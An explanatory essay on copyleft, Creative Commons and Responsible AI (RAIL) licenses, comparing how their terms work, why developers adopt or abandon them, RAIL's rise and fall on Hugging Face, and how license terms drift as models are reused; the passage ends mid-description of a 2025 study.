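# What Creative Commons, Copyleft and Responsible-AI Licenses Teach About Voluntary Rules for AI

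## What open licenses are and how they set private rules

An open license is a published set of terms under which the owner of a work lets anyone reuse it. Programmers began using such licenses widely in the late 1980s. Writers, musicians and photographers followed after 2002, and AI developers have attached such licenses to trained models since 2022. In return, people who reuse the work must usually credit the owner, publish source code, or avoid certain uses. Private organizations, not legislatures, drafted these rules, which apply to a work only if its owner chooses to attach them.

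A person who takes a photograph or writes a program automatically holds copyright in it. The law forbids everyone else to copy, adapt or publish the work without permission, apart from exceptions such as parody and criticism. A *license* is that permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it. A person who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and the ban on copying applies to them again. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) lists the minimum elements of any license: a licensor who holds exclusive rights, a licensee, an identified piece of intellectual property, and the restrictions.

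A standard public license offers everyone the same fixed terms, without negotiation or signatures. By contrast, a film studio that wants a song for a soundtrack negotiates price, territory and duration with the songwriter, and both sides sign. Under Section 5 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0* (1991), recipients can accept the license without signing it. They don't have to accept it, but nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program, so doing either counts as acceptance. Each new recipient also gets a license directly from the original owner, however many people have passed the copy along, so one text can govern millions of copies among strangers.

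*Private ordering* means rules that private parties make and maintain through licenses, contracts and shared practice instead of legislation. When Creative Commons launched its licenses in December 2002, its executive director, Glenn Otis Brown, praised the free software movement for having built a system on owners' consent, "independent of any legislative action". That independence is partial, because the owner's power to set conditions comes from copyright legislation. Creative Commons writes the license text and controls the name, but it is not a party to the licenses that photographers and authors grant using that text.

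### Three families

Copyleft is the oldest of the three. Stutz's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information* traces it to 1983, when the programmer Richard Stallman started the GNU Project to build a complete free operating system. ("Free" here means freedom; a distributor may charge money.) Stallman worried that if a programmer simply gave software to the public domain, a company could improve it, sell the result as a closed product and leave its customers without the freedom the author meant them to have. Under *copyleft*, as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes it, the author keeps the copyright and uses it to require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it, with source code, on the same terms. At first each GNU program had its own slightly different license. On 1 February 1989, according to the GNU text *introduction to the licenses*, Stallman and the attorney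 Jerry Cohen merged them into one, the General Public License or GPL. A *permissive license*, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires much less. It allows almost any reuse, including in closed products, if the notices stay in place.

Creative Commons extended the approach from software to cultural works. Its founders, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the web publisher Eric Eldred, set it up in 2001. They objected to a 1998 law in which the US Congress had extended copyright by 20 years, even for works already published. Lessig and Eldred fought the extension up to the Supreme Court and lost. Creative Commons presents its licenses as a way for creators to keep their copyright while sharing on less restrictive terms than "all rights reserved". The owner chooses from four elements. Attribution (BY) requires credit and is part of every license. NonCommercial (NC) forbids commercial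 use, and NoDerivatives (ND) forbids publishing altered versions. ShareAlike (SA), the counterpart of copyleft, requires adaptations to carry the same or a compatible license. No license can contain both SA and ND, because SA sets terms for publishing adaptations and ND forbids publishing them. Choosing SA, ND or neither, and then whether to add NC, gives six possible licenses, including BY-SA, which Wikipedia uses.

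Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) were first proposed in 2018, and a volunteer group, the RAIL Initiative, has promoted them since 2019. Researchers could publish a model and lose control over what people did with it, or withhold it, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. Ethical guidelines did not solve this problem because nobody could enforce them. Contractor and colleagues therefore proposed the *behavioral-use clause*, a license term that forbids or limits particular uses of a model, dataset or program. Some of their sample clauses turn ethical principles into license terms, such as a ban on imitating a person's voice to damage their reputation. Others reflect technical limits, such as a clause that bars using a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else.

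The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL license as one that contains use restrictions and a *pass-down clause*, which requires everyone downstream to keep those restrictions. The prefix "Open" means that the license charges nothing and lets recipients redistribute the work under terms of their own choosing, provided they keep the use restrictions. Whether a license with use restrictions should be called "open" is disputed. The letter "M" means that the restrictions cover the model. The BigScience research collaboration released BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages, under a RAIL license on 12 July 2022. The license's drafters then generalized the text for any AI model, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it for their own release that August. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) saw a repeat of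 the GPL's history, in which a license for one project became a reusable form.

### A photograph, a router and an image model

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of a harbor online under Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* (BY-SA). A travel company may print it on mugs and sell them, because the license allows commercial use in any medium. The company must name the photographer, keep the copyright notice, point to the license and mention any changes, in a way that suits the medium. If the company's designer reworks the photo into an illustrated poster and the company publishes it, the share-alike condition requires the company to release the poster under BY-SA or a license that Creative Commons has listed as compatible. The company also may not add terms or copy protection that restrict the rights the license grants.

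Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* says that using an unaltered photo in a larger work, such as a brochure, normally doesn't extend the ShareAlike condition to the rest of that work, and that adaptations kept inside an office trigger no duty. The company would breach the license if it put the poster on its website without the photographer's name and with "all rights reserved" underneath. The page is public, so the photographer could discover the breach by recognizing the harbor in the picture. Under the license's full text, the company's rights would end automatically upon the breach, but they would return if it fixed the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

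Suppose a manufacturer sells home routers whose firmware, the software stored in the device, includes a program under version 2 of the GPL. The manufacturer may run the program, rewrite it and test the result in its laboratory for years without having to share anything. Its duties begin with the first router it sells, because selling the device distributes a copy of the program. It must then supply the complete source code of the program and any work based on it, including the scripts that control compilation and installation, or enclose a written offer, valid for at least three years, to provide the source to anyone for the cost of copying. It must also mark the files it changed, include the license text, and license the modified program as a whole under the GPL. Separate programs that are merely stored on the same device are exempt.

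In a breach, a seller ships a product with neither the source code nor an offer to provide it, and ignores letters asking for the code. Any buyer who knows the product contains a GPL program can notice this. Finding the program in compiled firmware requires someone with the technical skill to take the firmware apart, and some people do this. Mitchell describes a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, having bought televisions made by Vizio, argued that they should have come with more source code. Version 2 of the GPL ends a violator's rights immediately, with no 30-day period to fix the breach, but customers who already have copies keep their rights as long as they comply.

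The third work is Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture. Its developers released the code and the *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that make it work, on 22 August 2022. Most recent consumer hardware could run it, Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported. That made it an *open-weight model*: anyone can download and run the weights, whatever the license. (Where "open-weight AI" ends and "open source AI" begins remains unsettled, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes.)

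*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) lets a small design studio copy the licensed model, retrain it on its own drawings, sell access to it and keep the generated pictures, in which the licensor claims no rights. If the studio passes the model on, which includes offering it over the internet, it must provide the license, mark changed files and include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in its agreement with the next user. The studio must also follow Attachment A, which prohibits eleven uses, including breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, harassing people, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others, giving medical advice, and generating information for law enforcement or asylum procedures.

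Some breaches of this license are much easier to detect than others. If the studio publishes its retrained version on a public download page under terms that omit Attachment A, anyone who compares the two licenses will find the breach. But if an employee takes a copy home and generates humiliating pictures of a neighbor, only the employee sees it happen. Even if the pictures later appear online, the neighbor cannot tell from them which model produced them or under what license. Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a licensor has no obvious way to do so once the file is on a private computer.

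The studio also has more responsibility for others than the router maker does. Under version 2 of the GPL, distributors do not have to enforce the license against third parties. OpenRAIL-M obliges distributors to "require" their users to comply, though Mitchell could not tell from the wording whether they must sue violators or only include the clause.

### Publishing and using

RAIL licenses differ most sharply from the older families in when their duties begin. Attribution and copyleft duties begin when a copy reaches someone else, so at least one outsider has something to inspect. Under version 2 of the GPL, "The act of running the Program is not restricted". The uses that OpenRAIL-M governs, however, include running the model, retraining it, evaluating it and creating content with it. Behavioral-use clauses like these apply to use itself, much of which happens where no outsider is present.

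Compliance with behavioral-use clauses is also harder to verify than compliance with BY-SA or the GPL. A company that honors BY-SA or the GPL produces a credit line or a source archive, and a missing credit line is evidence of a violation. Honoring a behavioral-use clause means refraining from doing something, so outsiders can't tell a user who never made harassing images from one who made them and kept quiet. Several of the prohibitions also depend on purpose. Whether a fabricated photograph of a politician falls under Attachment A depends partly on whether its maker meant to harm someone, which may not be clear from the image alone. Contractor and colleagues noted the general difficulty early, observing that an owner can spot unlicensed use of an online photo far more easily than unlicensed use of autocorrection software.

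This distinction has exceptions. The NonCommercial element already depended on the purpose of a use two decades before the first well-known models were released under RAIL licenses. Under the GPL, a company that runs modified software on its own servers distributes no copy and so doesn't have to share its source code. The GNU Project wrote a variant, the Affero GPL, to close that gap for services open to the public. Some misuse of models is also visible, since disinformation works only if people see it.

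Enforcement also depends on where the model runs. With *hosted access*, people use a model through its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor how they use it. Providers publish acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses and can read much like Attachment A. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's ban on generating content for election campaigns. A provider that finds a customer breaking such a rule can close the account the same day. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to close and can only sue or ask the user to stop.

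The duties also burden some people much more than others. Crediting a photographer takes a minute. Copyleft is more demanding because a company gives up exclusive control over its own improvements, although the GNU Project reports that employers who learn they cannot lawfully distribute an improved program any other way usually release it as free software rather than throw it away. A behavioral-use clause places no burden on most users, because they never wanted to do what it forbids. The few who did, whose conduct the clause is meant to change, lose the whole value of their project.

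| Family and term | What it asks | Of whom | When | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft (GPL) | Offer source code; license the modified program on the same terms | Anyone who distributes the program | On distribution | Preparing the source; losing exclusive control over one's own changes |
| Creative Commons: attribution | Credit the creator, point to the license, note changes | Anyone who publishes the work | On publication | A few lines of text |
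| Creative Commons: share-alike | Put the same or a compatible license on adaptations | Anyone who publishes an adaptation | On publication | Losing exclusive control over the adaptation |
| RAIL: pass-down clause | Bind the next user to the same use restrictions | Anyone who redistributes or hosts the model | On distribution or hosting | Adding terms to one's own agreements |
| RAIL: behavioral-use clause | Refrain from the listed uses | Every user | At each use, public or private | Nothing for most users; for the rest, the forbidden project |

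## Why people adopt a license

A license spreads when an owner chooses it for a new work, or when the terms on an existing work require everyone who builds on it to keep those terms. Both count as adoption, but only the owner's choice is evidence that somebody wanted the terms, and even then the owner may just have accepted the default on a form. Adoption counts are therefore a poor measure of support for a license's rules unless it is also clear how the works got the license.

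Five causes could explain why people adopt a license: defaults that a software tool fills in, large *anchor projects* whose terms other people inherit or imitate, menus on the platforms where people publish, mandates from funders, and the adopter's own interest. These causes would produce different patterns of adoption. A license that spreads through a default should be common wherever people use the tool and rare elsewhere, whatever its text contains. If a license spreads through an anchor project, its use should rise and fall with that project's. If owners choose a license out of self-interest, they should switch when their interest changes.

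Most of what people publish has no license. *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that 80% or more of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub are unlicensed. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* reports that almost 70% of the roughly 2.9 million models the firm scanned in spring 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing AI models, have no license. Copyright law forbids others to copy unlicensed work, which is seldom what people intend when they upload it to a public site. The most likely explanation is that neither site requires people to choose a license. The percentages below are shares of licensed work only.

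### How copyleft lost its majority

Copyleft licenses once covered most open source projects, but RedMonk estimates that permissive licenses overtook them sometime between 2014 and 2017. No single dataset tracks license use from copyleft's majority to the present, so RedMonk combined a discontinued series by the company Black Duck, an archive of GitHub activity, and deps.dev, an index of the registries from which programmers install software packages.

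RedMonk attributes copyleft's earlier majority partly to a few very popular copyleft projects, such as the operating-system kernel Linux and the database MySQL. Anyone who distributed a modified version of either program had to keep the GPL, and programmers who wrote separate tools for Linux users could use a license they already knew. Linux and MySQL kept the GPL, but copyleft lost its majority because people starting new projects, who had no legal obligation to use the GPL, chose non-copyleft licenses.

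Self-interest explains much of why people choose a particular license. Someone who publishes a software library usually wants many programmers to use it in their own programs, but a company that sells closed software will avoid the library if its license would oblige the company to publish its own code. Consistent with this, RedMonk's comparison shows that version 2 of the GPL is 34 times more common on GitHub, which hosts code of every kind, than among the packages in deps.dev, which are published for others to reuse.

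Among the permissive licenses, companies tended to prefer Apache because it addresses patents and MIT doesn't mention them. Institutions also helped Apache spread. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which began hosting shared cloud software in 2015, favored it, and Google released its machine-learning library TensorFlow under it the same year. Apache's share began to climb in 2017 and reached about 30% in 2022.

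The fall in the permissive share on GitHub, from 82% in 2022 to 73% in 2025, is weak evidence that programmers' preferences have shifted partly back toward copyleft. RedMonk warns that the samples after 2022 are oddly small, the 2025 one dramatically so, and it finds no similar shift in the package data. It also suspects that a sharp drop in Apache's share and a jump in MIT's in 2023, both in the same shrunken GitHub sample, are artifacts.

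Two companies provide firmer evidence that copyleft still attracts adopters, although their motives were very different from Stallman's. Elastic, which makes search software, and Redis, which makes a database, each replaced an open source license with *source-available* terms, Elastic in 2021 and Redis in 2024. These terms let people read the code but stop cloud companies from selling it as a service. Both times, Amazon backed a rival version that developers built from the last openly licensed code. Elastic then added the Affero GPL as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. Both returned to open source through a copyleft license they had not used for these products before. The Affero GPL suits a company in this position because its copyleft terms, unlike those of the ordinary GPL, apply to competitors that offer modified versions as an online service.

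Well-known products such as MongoDB and Terraform use source-available licenses, but very few others have followed, and the licenses remain too rare for RedMonk to measure in a statistically meaningful way. People who admire MongoDB's software have no obligation to copy its terms, and most don't run a business that a cloud company might undercut.

### The license that npm filled in

npm is the registry for packages written in JavaScript, and by far the largest of its kind, with roughly three times as many packages as the other registries in RedMonk's sample combined. A programmer who starts a new package can run the command "npm init", which asks a few questions and proposes an answer to each. For years the proposed license was ISC, a short permissive text that asks practically the same of users as MIT. Pressing the Enter key accepted it.

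RedMonk found ISC 31 times more common in the package data than on GitHub. This is close to a natural experiment, because many of the same programmers use both services and only npm preselected the license. It is imperfect because the GPL was 34 times more common on GitHub than in the package data, and no default produced that gap. People who publish packages evidently differ from people who keep code on GitHub in ways that can greatly change a license's share.

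The default is the only good explanation for ISC's prominence. Package authors have a commercial reason to avoid the GPL, but they have no comparable reason to prefer ISC to MIT, because the two licenses permit the same uses. Package publishers in general do not share the preference for ISC either. Packages on Maven, the Java registry, lean heavily towards Apache, in keeping with the habits of Java programmers.

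The experiment is weaker evidence about more demanding licenses. Programmers lost nothing by accepting ISC over the likely alternative, so they had no reason to change the default. Any company whose lawyers looked at a preselected GPL would have resisted it. A preselected behavioral-use clause falls somewhere between the two, since only a few users have a reason to refuse it.

### Menus and mandates behind Creative Commons

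Creative Commons keeps no register of licensed works, so it estimates their number from platforms' figures and web searches. Its estimates rose from about 50 million works in 2006 to 400 million in 2010, 1.1 billion in 2015 and 1.4 billion in 2017, and it has since put the total above two billion.

Roughly a third of the 2015 total were photographs on Flickr, which added a license menu in 2004, less than two years after Creative Commons published its first licenses. Flickr's default is "all rights reserved", so members who use a Creative Commons license chose it deliberately, whereas npm users with ISC packages may not have. But members can also make that license the default for all later uploads, so one decision can cover thousands of pictures, and the number of licensed works grew much faster than the number of people who thought about licensing.

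The options a site offered also determined which license people used. Since 2011, YouTube has offered uploaders two choices, its standard terms or Creative Commons Attribution. A video maker who prefers ShareAlike or NonCommercial has to write that in the description, where few viewers would find it. Flickr offered all six licenses, but for years after Creative Commons published version 4.0 in 2013, its menu still listed version 2.0, and members kept applying the old version to new photographs. Wikipedia offers no choice, since everyone who saves an edit agrees to license it under BY-SA.

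Some people adopt a license because their funders require it. From April 2013 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the UK research councils required the Creative Commons Attribution license on articles whose publication fees they paid. The Gates Foundation adopted a similar rule in 2015. Since 2021 cOAlition S, a group of mainly European funders, has required the Attribution license by default for articles from research they fund. The US Department of Labor also required it for teaching materials from a community-college program worth nearly two billion dollars.

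Under a mandate of this kind, scientists can't choose among licenses. A grant holder who dislikes a company reprinting the article for profit has to permit it anyway. The funder can also enforce the rule in ways Creative Commons can't, by withholding part of a grant or counting a breach against the next application. These articles carry the license because a funder required it, and an AI license would need a backer with similar financial power to be adopted for the same reason.

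Behavioral-use licenses have had only mild official encouragement. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) mentions that PEReN, a French government center that advises regulators on digital technology, prefers very open models whose license rules out unethical use. PEReN attaches no money to that preference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, makes a RAIL license available to researchers who publish at its conferences but does not require them to use it.

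### RAIL's rise and fall on Hugging Face

A developer who publishes a model on Hugging Face can describe it in a *model card*, a text file with a block of metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site displays the license from this block and lets visitors filter models by their metadata. Researchers who measure RAIL adoption count these license entries. An entry shows the license the uploader chose, even if the uploader had no right to apply it. RedMonk notes that some models carry an Apache entry although their makers trained them with Meta's Llama, whose terms do not allow that license.

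On this measure, RAIL licenses spread fast. In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues found 209 models under RAIL licenses in September 2022, a month after the release of Stable Diffusion, or 1% of licensed models. The share was 10% by January 2023 and 24.0% a year later, behind Apache (38.1%) but ahead of MIT (17.5%) and Creative Commons (7.5%). An independent count in *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (Keller and Bonato, 2023) gives lower shares for the first months, 0.5% and then 7%, perhaps partly because it includes only OpenRAIL licenses. In both counts, the share grew at least tenfold in about four months.

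| Date | Count by | Licenses included | Models | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Keller and Bonato | OpenRAIL | not given | 0.5% |
| September 2022 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | RAIL family | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | Keller and Bonato | OpenRAIL | not given | 7% |
| January 2023 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | RAIL family | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | RAIL family, with Llama 2 counted separately | 41,700 | 24.0% |
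| May 2025 | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Any license with behavioral-use clauses | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

By May 2025, the share of licensed models that used a RAIL license had halved to 12.1%. The number of RAIL models had nearly doubled to about 79,000, but the total number of licensed models had almost quadrupled to nearly 650,000. McDuff and colleagues describe this in their 2025 paper as continued large-scale adoption. That is fair in absolute numbers, but most new licensed models used other licenses.

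The change in definition makes the fall look smaller than it was. The 2024 study counted 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license separately, although that license contains behavioral-use clauses. In 2025 the researchers announced that they would not distinguish between licenses with the RAIL name and others with such clauses, such as those for Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek. Adding the Llama 2 models raises the January 2024 figure to about 45,300 models, or 26%. Under the wider definition, the share fell by more than half, and the number of models grew by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.9.

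The shift is clearer in growth rates than in totals. RAIL licenses accounted for about 28% of the net increase in licensed models on Hugging Face during 2023, but at most 8% between January 2024 and May 2025. The monthly increase in RAIL models also fell, from about 3,100 to at most 2,300, while the site as a whole was growing faster than ever.

RedMonk's spring 2026 scan is not directly comparable, because it treats OpenRAIL as one family and lists model-specific licenses such as Llama's separately. Apache is the most common license, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT, and OpenRAIL is third. More than two thirds of licensed models use a license approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source software. RAIL licenses are still used on a substantial number of models, but on fewer than permissive licenses are.

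In January 2024 RAIL licenses ranked second by number of models but only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models never reach 200 downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of the site's own figures by the Chinese business news outlet 华尔街见闻. A count of models thus gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a system that thousands of companies run. But small models dominate download counts. Those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, so the download ranking partly reflects the licenses those models happen to have.

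### Inherited or chosen

Most of the RAIL-licensed models of 2023 were probably derived from Stable Diffusion. Several kinds of evidence suggest this, but the exact share is unknown because the published counts don't separate inherited licenses from newly chosen ones.

Few developers build a model from scratch. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies between models on Hugging Face and classified half of them as *fine-tunes*, in which someone trains an existing model further on new material. Another third were *adapters*, small add-on files that change a model's behavior. An adapter may be less than a hundredth the size of the original model, and a hobbyist can train one on a single graphics processor. Stable Diffusion was the image model available to hobbyists, and thousands of them trained it to produce their favorite characters, styles and faces. McDuff and colleagues found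 that text-to-image models were the most common type under behavioral-use licenses, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion.

The license required these people only to keep its use restrictions, so a careful developer could have written a new license that included them. Hardly any hobbyist would go to that trouble, and the usual software made it unnecessary.

Many people trained their adapters with scripts from Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image generators. In a copy of one script on Hugging Face, a function writes the model card at the end of training and includes the line "license: creativeml-openrail-m". The user doesn't have to type or approve anything. The same line appears in a script preserved in OpenI's *test dreambooth lora* for DreamBooth, a method of teaching a model one particular subject from a few pictures. Both scripts fill in the name of the base model automatically,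 but the license is fixed text, so somebody who used an Apache-licensed model would still have received a model card listing the OpenRAIL license.

A later script for Stable Diffusion XL, in a copy on GitHub, contains the same line, although Stability AI released the finished model under a successor license with a different name. Apparently whoever adapted the script carried the line over. This resembles the npm default, except that the terms behind the line were at least mostly the right ones.

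Some uploaders did choose a license themselves, but chose the wrong one. In *Update license*, a Hugging Face user asks the maker of a Stable Diffusion derivative to replace its Apache license, because the original model's use restrictions must still apply. On 20 September 2022, julien-c (2022), a Hugging Face employee, proposed in *Honor the original license* that the OpenRAIL entry be added to another person's copy of the model, and the owner accepted. So in the first weeks, the platform's employees spread the license manually. The company had a stake in the outcome, because Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a leading advocate of OpenRAIL, belonged to both Hugging Face and the RAIL Initiative.

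The best evidence that people choose licenses deliberately comes from a website where they can compose their own RAIL license. McDuff and colleagues opened it in March 2024 and counted 308 complete licenses after 14 months, excluding obvious tests. The site had little advertising, and people used it to license works such as vision systems for ships, autonomous driving software and medical analysis tools. ResearchRAIL, which limits a work to research, was the most popular of the three license types offered. People who composed a license often wanted more control than OpenRAIL gives them.

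Over roughly the same period, tens of thousands of models with RAIL licenses appeared on Hugging Face, more than a hundred times the number of licenses made with the generator. The comparison is rough, because one license can cover several models, and developers who want a standard text can pick it from Hugging Face's menu without using the generator. Still, developers who chose a license deliberately but left no other trace of that choice are unlikely to account for so large a gap.

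Platform menus probably also influenced which licenses people chose. The page for the Open Source Initiative's *Should we use open source licenses for ML/AI models?*, a webinar with the attorney Mary Hardy, lists among its topics why the Academic Free License 3.0 is so popular for models. Few programmers choose that license for software. It may be popular for models only because it comes first in an alphabetical list, although a few prolific uploaders could also account for its popularity.

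Adoption by inheritance need not count against RAIL. The drafters wrote the pass-down clause so that the restrictions would spread without anyone having to be persuaded, and in 2023 a very large number of models did at least carry the right label. Muñoz Ferrandis argues that the licenses can act as a social institution and shape what the community regards as responsible sharing. On that view, how people first encounter the licenses matters little, provided they get used to the idea.

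The later figures are evidence against this hope. Developers who moved from Stable Diffusion to a base model under Apache could still add use restrictions to their own versions, since Apache permits additional terms on modifications. If the earlier license had created a habit, many would have done so and the RAIL share would have held up. Instead, it fell as the popular base models changed. Keller and Bonato had already judged OpenRAIL's impact limited in early 2023, at the height of its growth, because more than 80% of licensed models were under permissive software licenses.

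The leading anchor project is now Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, most of them released under the Apache license. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Toscano (2025) studied about 20,000 models whose descriptions used the word "open" and found that Qwen was their most common base. By December 2026, developers had published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's figures. That is more than twice the number of models that had behavioral-use clauses in May 2025. The maker of the most useful base model has more influence over the terms that reach ordinary developers than anyone who drafts a license.

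Toscano suggests that platforms should make uploaders select a license and then validate the choice. This would reduce the number of uploads without a license, which are now the majority, and visitors would know how they may use the material. It would also give the menu's designer a lot of influence over which licenses people choose, because people in a hurry tend to pick the first option.

### What four adopters said

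Somebody had to choose RAIL for the base models before others could inherit it. For a 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues held half-hour interviews with four AI researchers and developers who had chosen RAIL in the previous two years for language and code models, robotics software and computer vision. The four had between 8 and 30 years of experience in the field.

They said they wanted to release their work but worried about what others would do with it. One spoke of "concerns within the community and internal values about uses of the model". Another said that existing open source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission". The roboticist wanted a ban on destroying property and harming people, since a robot can do physical damage and ordinary software licenses don't address it. They also felt that the Apache license hadn't been written with machine learning in mind.

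Convenience also mattered. One participant, a researcher and entrepreneur, said that adapting a license was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. Another left the existing text unchanged because readers find it hard to tell licenses apart. The participants liked the idea of a form with boxes to tick. Ready-made text influenced even people with a strong ethical motive, much as Creative Commons' forms had influenced photographers.

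Four interviews can show only that such motives exist. All four participants had already adopted a responsible-AI license, so the interviews don't cover why someone might consider one and decide against it. None of the participants represented the hobbyists who make up most of the count. Several of the researchers had also helped create RAIL, so participants may well have been polite about it. The interviews do explain the behavior of a few teams at the top of the chain, whose choices everyone else inherits.

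### Developers who changed their terms

Since 2025 several of those teams have switched licenses, mostly to more permissive ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its early models under its own license, which was permissive except for a list of prohibited uses. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's more recent models have moved to the MIT license. The change came with the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the company said in its announcement that the purpose was clear open access. Google released three generations of its Gemma models under terms that included a prohibited-use policy. It released Gemma 4 under the Apache license in April 2026 and presented the change as a response to developer feedback.

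Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, moved slightly in the other direction. It released its first open models under the plain MIT license, but for Kimi K2, in July 2025, it added a condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. RedMonk regards such a "Modified MIT" license as neither MIT nor open source. The condition gives Moonshot publicity and does not prohibit any use of the model, so it has little to do with the four interviewees' concerns.

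These companies have said little about their reasons beyond a sentence or two in product announcements, which are likely to be flattering. Lawyers who deal with the licenses are more specific. Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat told TechTarget that custom model licenses are unfamiliar and that their use restrictions, even when well intended, are hard to interpret. A business that wants to build on such a model has to pay someone to work out what the license allows, an expense it can avoid by using a comparable model under Apache.

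In 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia replaced its own license language with OpenMDW, a new permissive license for models. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which publishes OpenMDW, thinks Nvidia wanted to stop getting constant questions about what its terms meant. Both men work for organizations with something to promote, Red Hat its open source software and the Linux Foundation its license. Their explanation is still plausible because it fits what the companies did.

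Permissive licenses also suit the way developers of open models make money. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a Mozilla report that puts open models at 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. A company that gives away its weights has to profit from something else. Nvidia and AMD released more new models in 2026 than any other company, many of them tuned to show off their own chips, and a license that deters customers could lose them chip sales. A laboratory that wants its models to become the standard base for other people's work is at a disadvantage if it keeps restrictions that a competitor has dropped. The EU's AI Act adds a smaller incentive by relaxing some duties for models under free and open source licenses.

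This kind of competition has gone furthest in China. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have permissive terms, according to Hugging Face figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Alibaba had earlier released some Qwen models under a license that required companies with over 100 million users to ask for permission.

Some leading models still carry restrictions. In May 2026, Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk examined 68 models and found that 40 had weights available in some form. Under a classification that the G7 governments were about to publish, 20 of these qualified as "open weights" and the other 20 as the more restricted "weights available". Five of the ten most-used open models in Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved license. Meta kept its conditions for Llama, including the requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate license.

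Many of the surviving terms protect the developer's business, which gives the developer a lasting reason to keep them. Meta's threshold prevents its largest competitors from using Llama freely, and Moonshot's condition advertises Kimi. A ban on harassment or disinformation benefits strangers, while the developer loses users. DeepSeek and Google both dropped such bans within a few years of adopting them, and no law, funder or platform stopped them.

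## How license terms get lost as models and data are reused

A ban in an owner's license has to reach people who never deal with the owner. The pass-down clause requires everyone who redistributes the work to include the license terms, and it can fail as soon as one of them leaves the terms out. *License drift* is the resulting loss or replacement of obligations as a work passes from dataset to model to application.

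### What each person must attach

Suppose a museum publishes a dataset of captioned photographs under BY-SA. A laboratory trains an image model on them and releases the weights under OpenRAIL-M. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on watercolors, and a developer builds a greeting-card application with the fine-tuned model.

The museum has to state its license where people will see it, since people can't pass on terms they don't know about. The laboratory must credit the museum if it republishes the photographs. It has obligations for the model only if a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, which is unsettled. If it does, the model would need BY-SA or a compatible license, and the laboratory could not add use restrictions.

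The laboratory supplies a copy of OpenRAIL-M, including Attachment A, with the weights. The hobbyist must pass on that copy, mark the changed files and include the use restrictions in the terms for the watercolor version. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that BigCode's version of the license also requires people who share a modified model to provide a model card at least as good as the original. The application developer must pass on the terms if the application includes the weights or offers the model to the public from a server, but can still license their own code under MIT. People who only make greeting cards don't have to attach anything, but they must also follow the use restrictions.

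Company licenses can require more. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who redistributes Meta's Llama 4 must supply the license agreement, keep an attribution notice in a text file and display the words "Built with Llama". The name of any new model built with it must also start with "Llama".

The GPL and BY-SA largely set the terms the next person must use, and the GPL forbids adding restrictions. OpenRAIL-M requires the next person to keep only the use restrictions, and BigCode's version allows "a similar" set, so the wording can change a little each time the model is passed on.

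OpenRAIL-M also relies on each distributor to put the restrictions into the next agreement. If the hobbyist leaves them out, the application developer may never have agreed to them. Under the GPL and BY-SA, by contrast, every recipient gets a license to the original work directly from its owner, even if the person who passed on the copy mislabeled it.

### Tracing licenses into applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often license terms are preserved through this chain. In April 2025 they collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. The metadata for some models lists their training datasets, which let the researchers link those models to the datasets.

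To link models to applications, the researchers took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for each model's name in Python files. Because a name may appear only in a comment, they analyzed each file's structure and used about 11,000 known code patterns to keep the files whose active code calls the model. This gave them 136,375 repositories that use 6,999 models. They then identified the licenses in each repository with ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts. Finally, they sorted all licenses into categories, such as permissive or non-commercial, and compared the categories at the two ends of each link.

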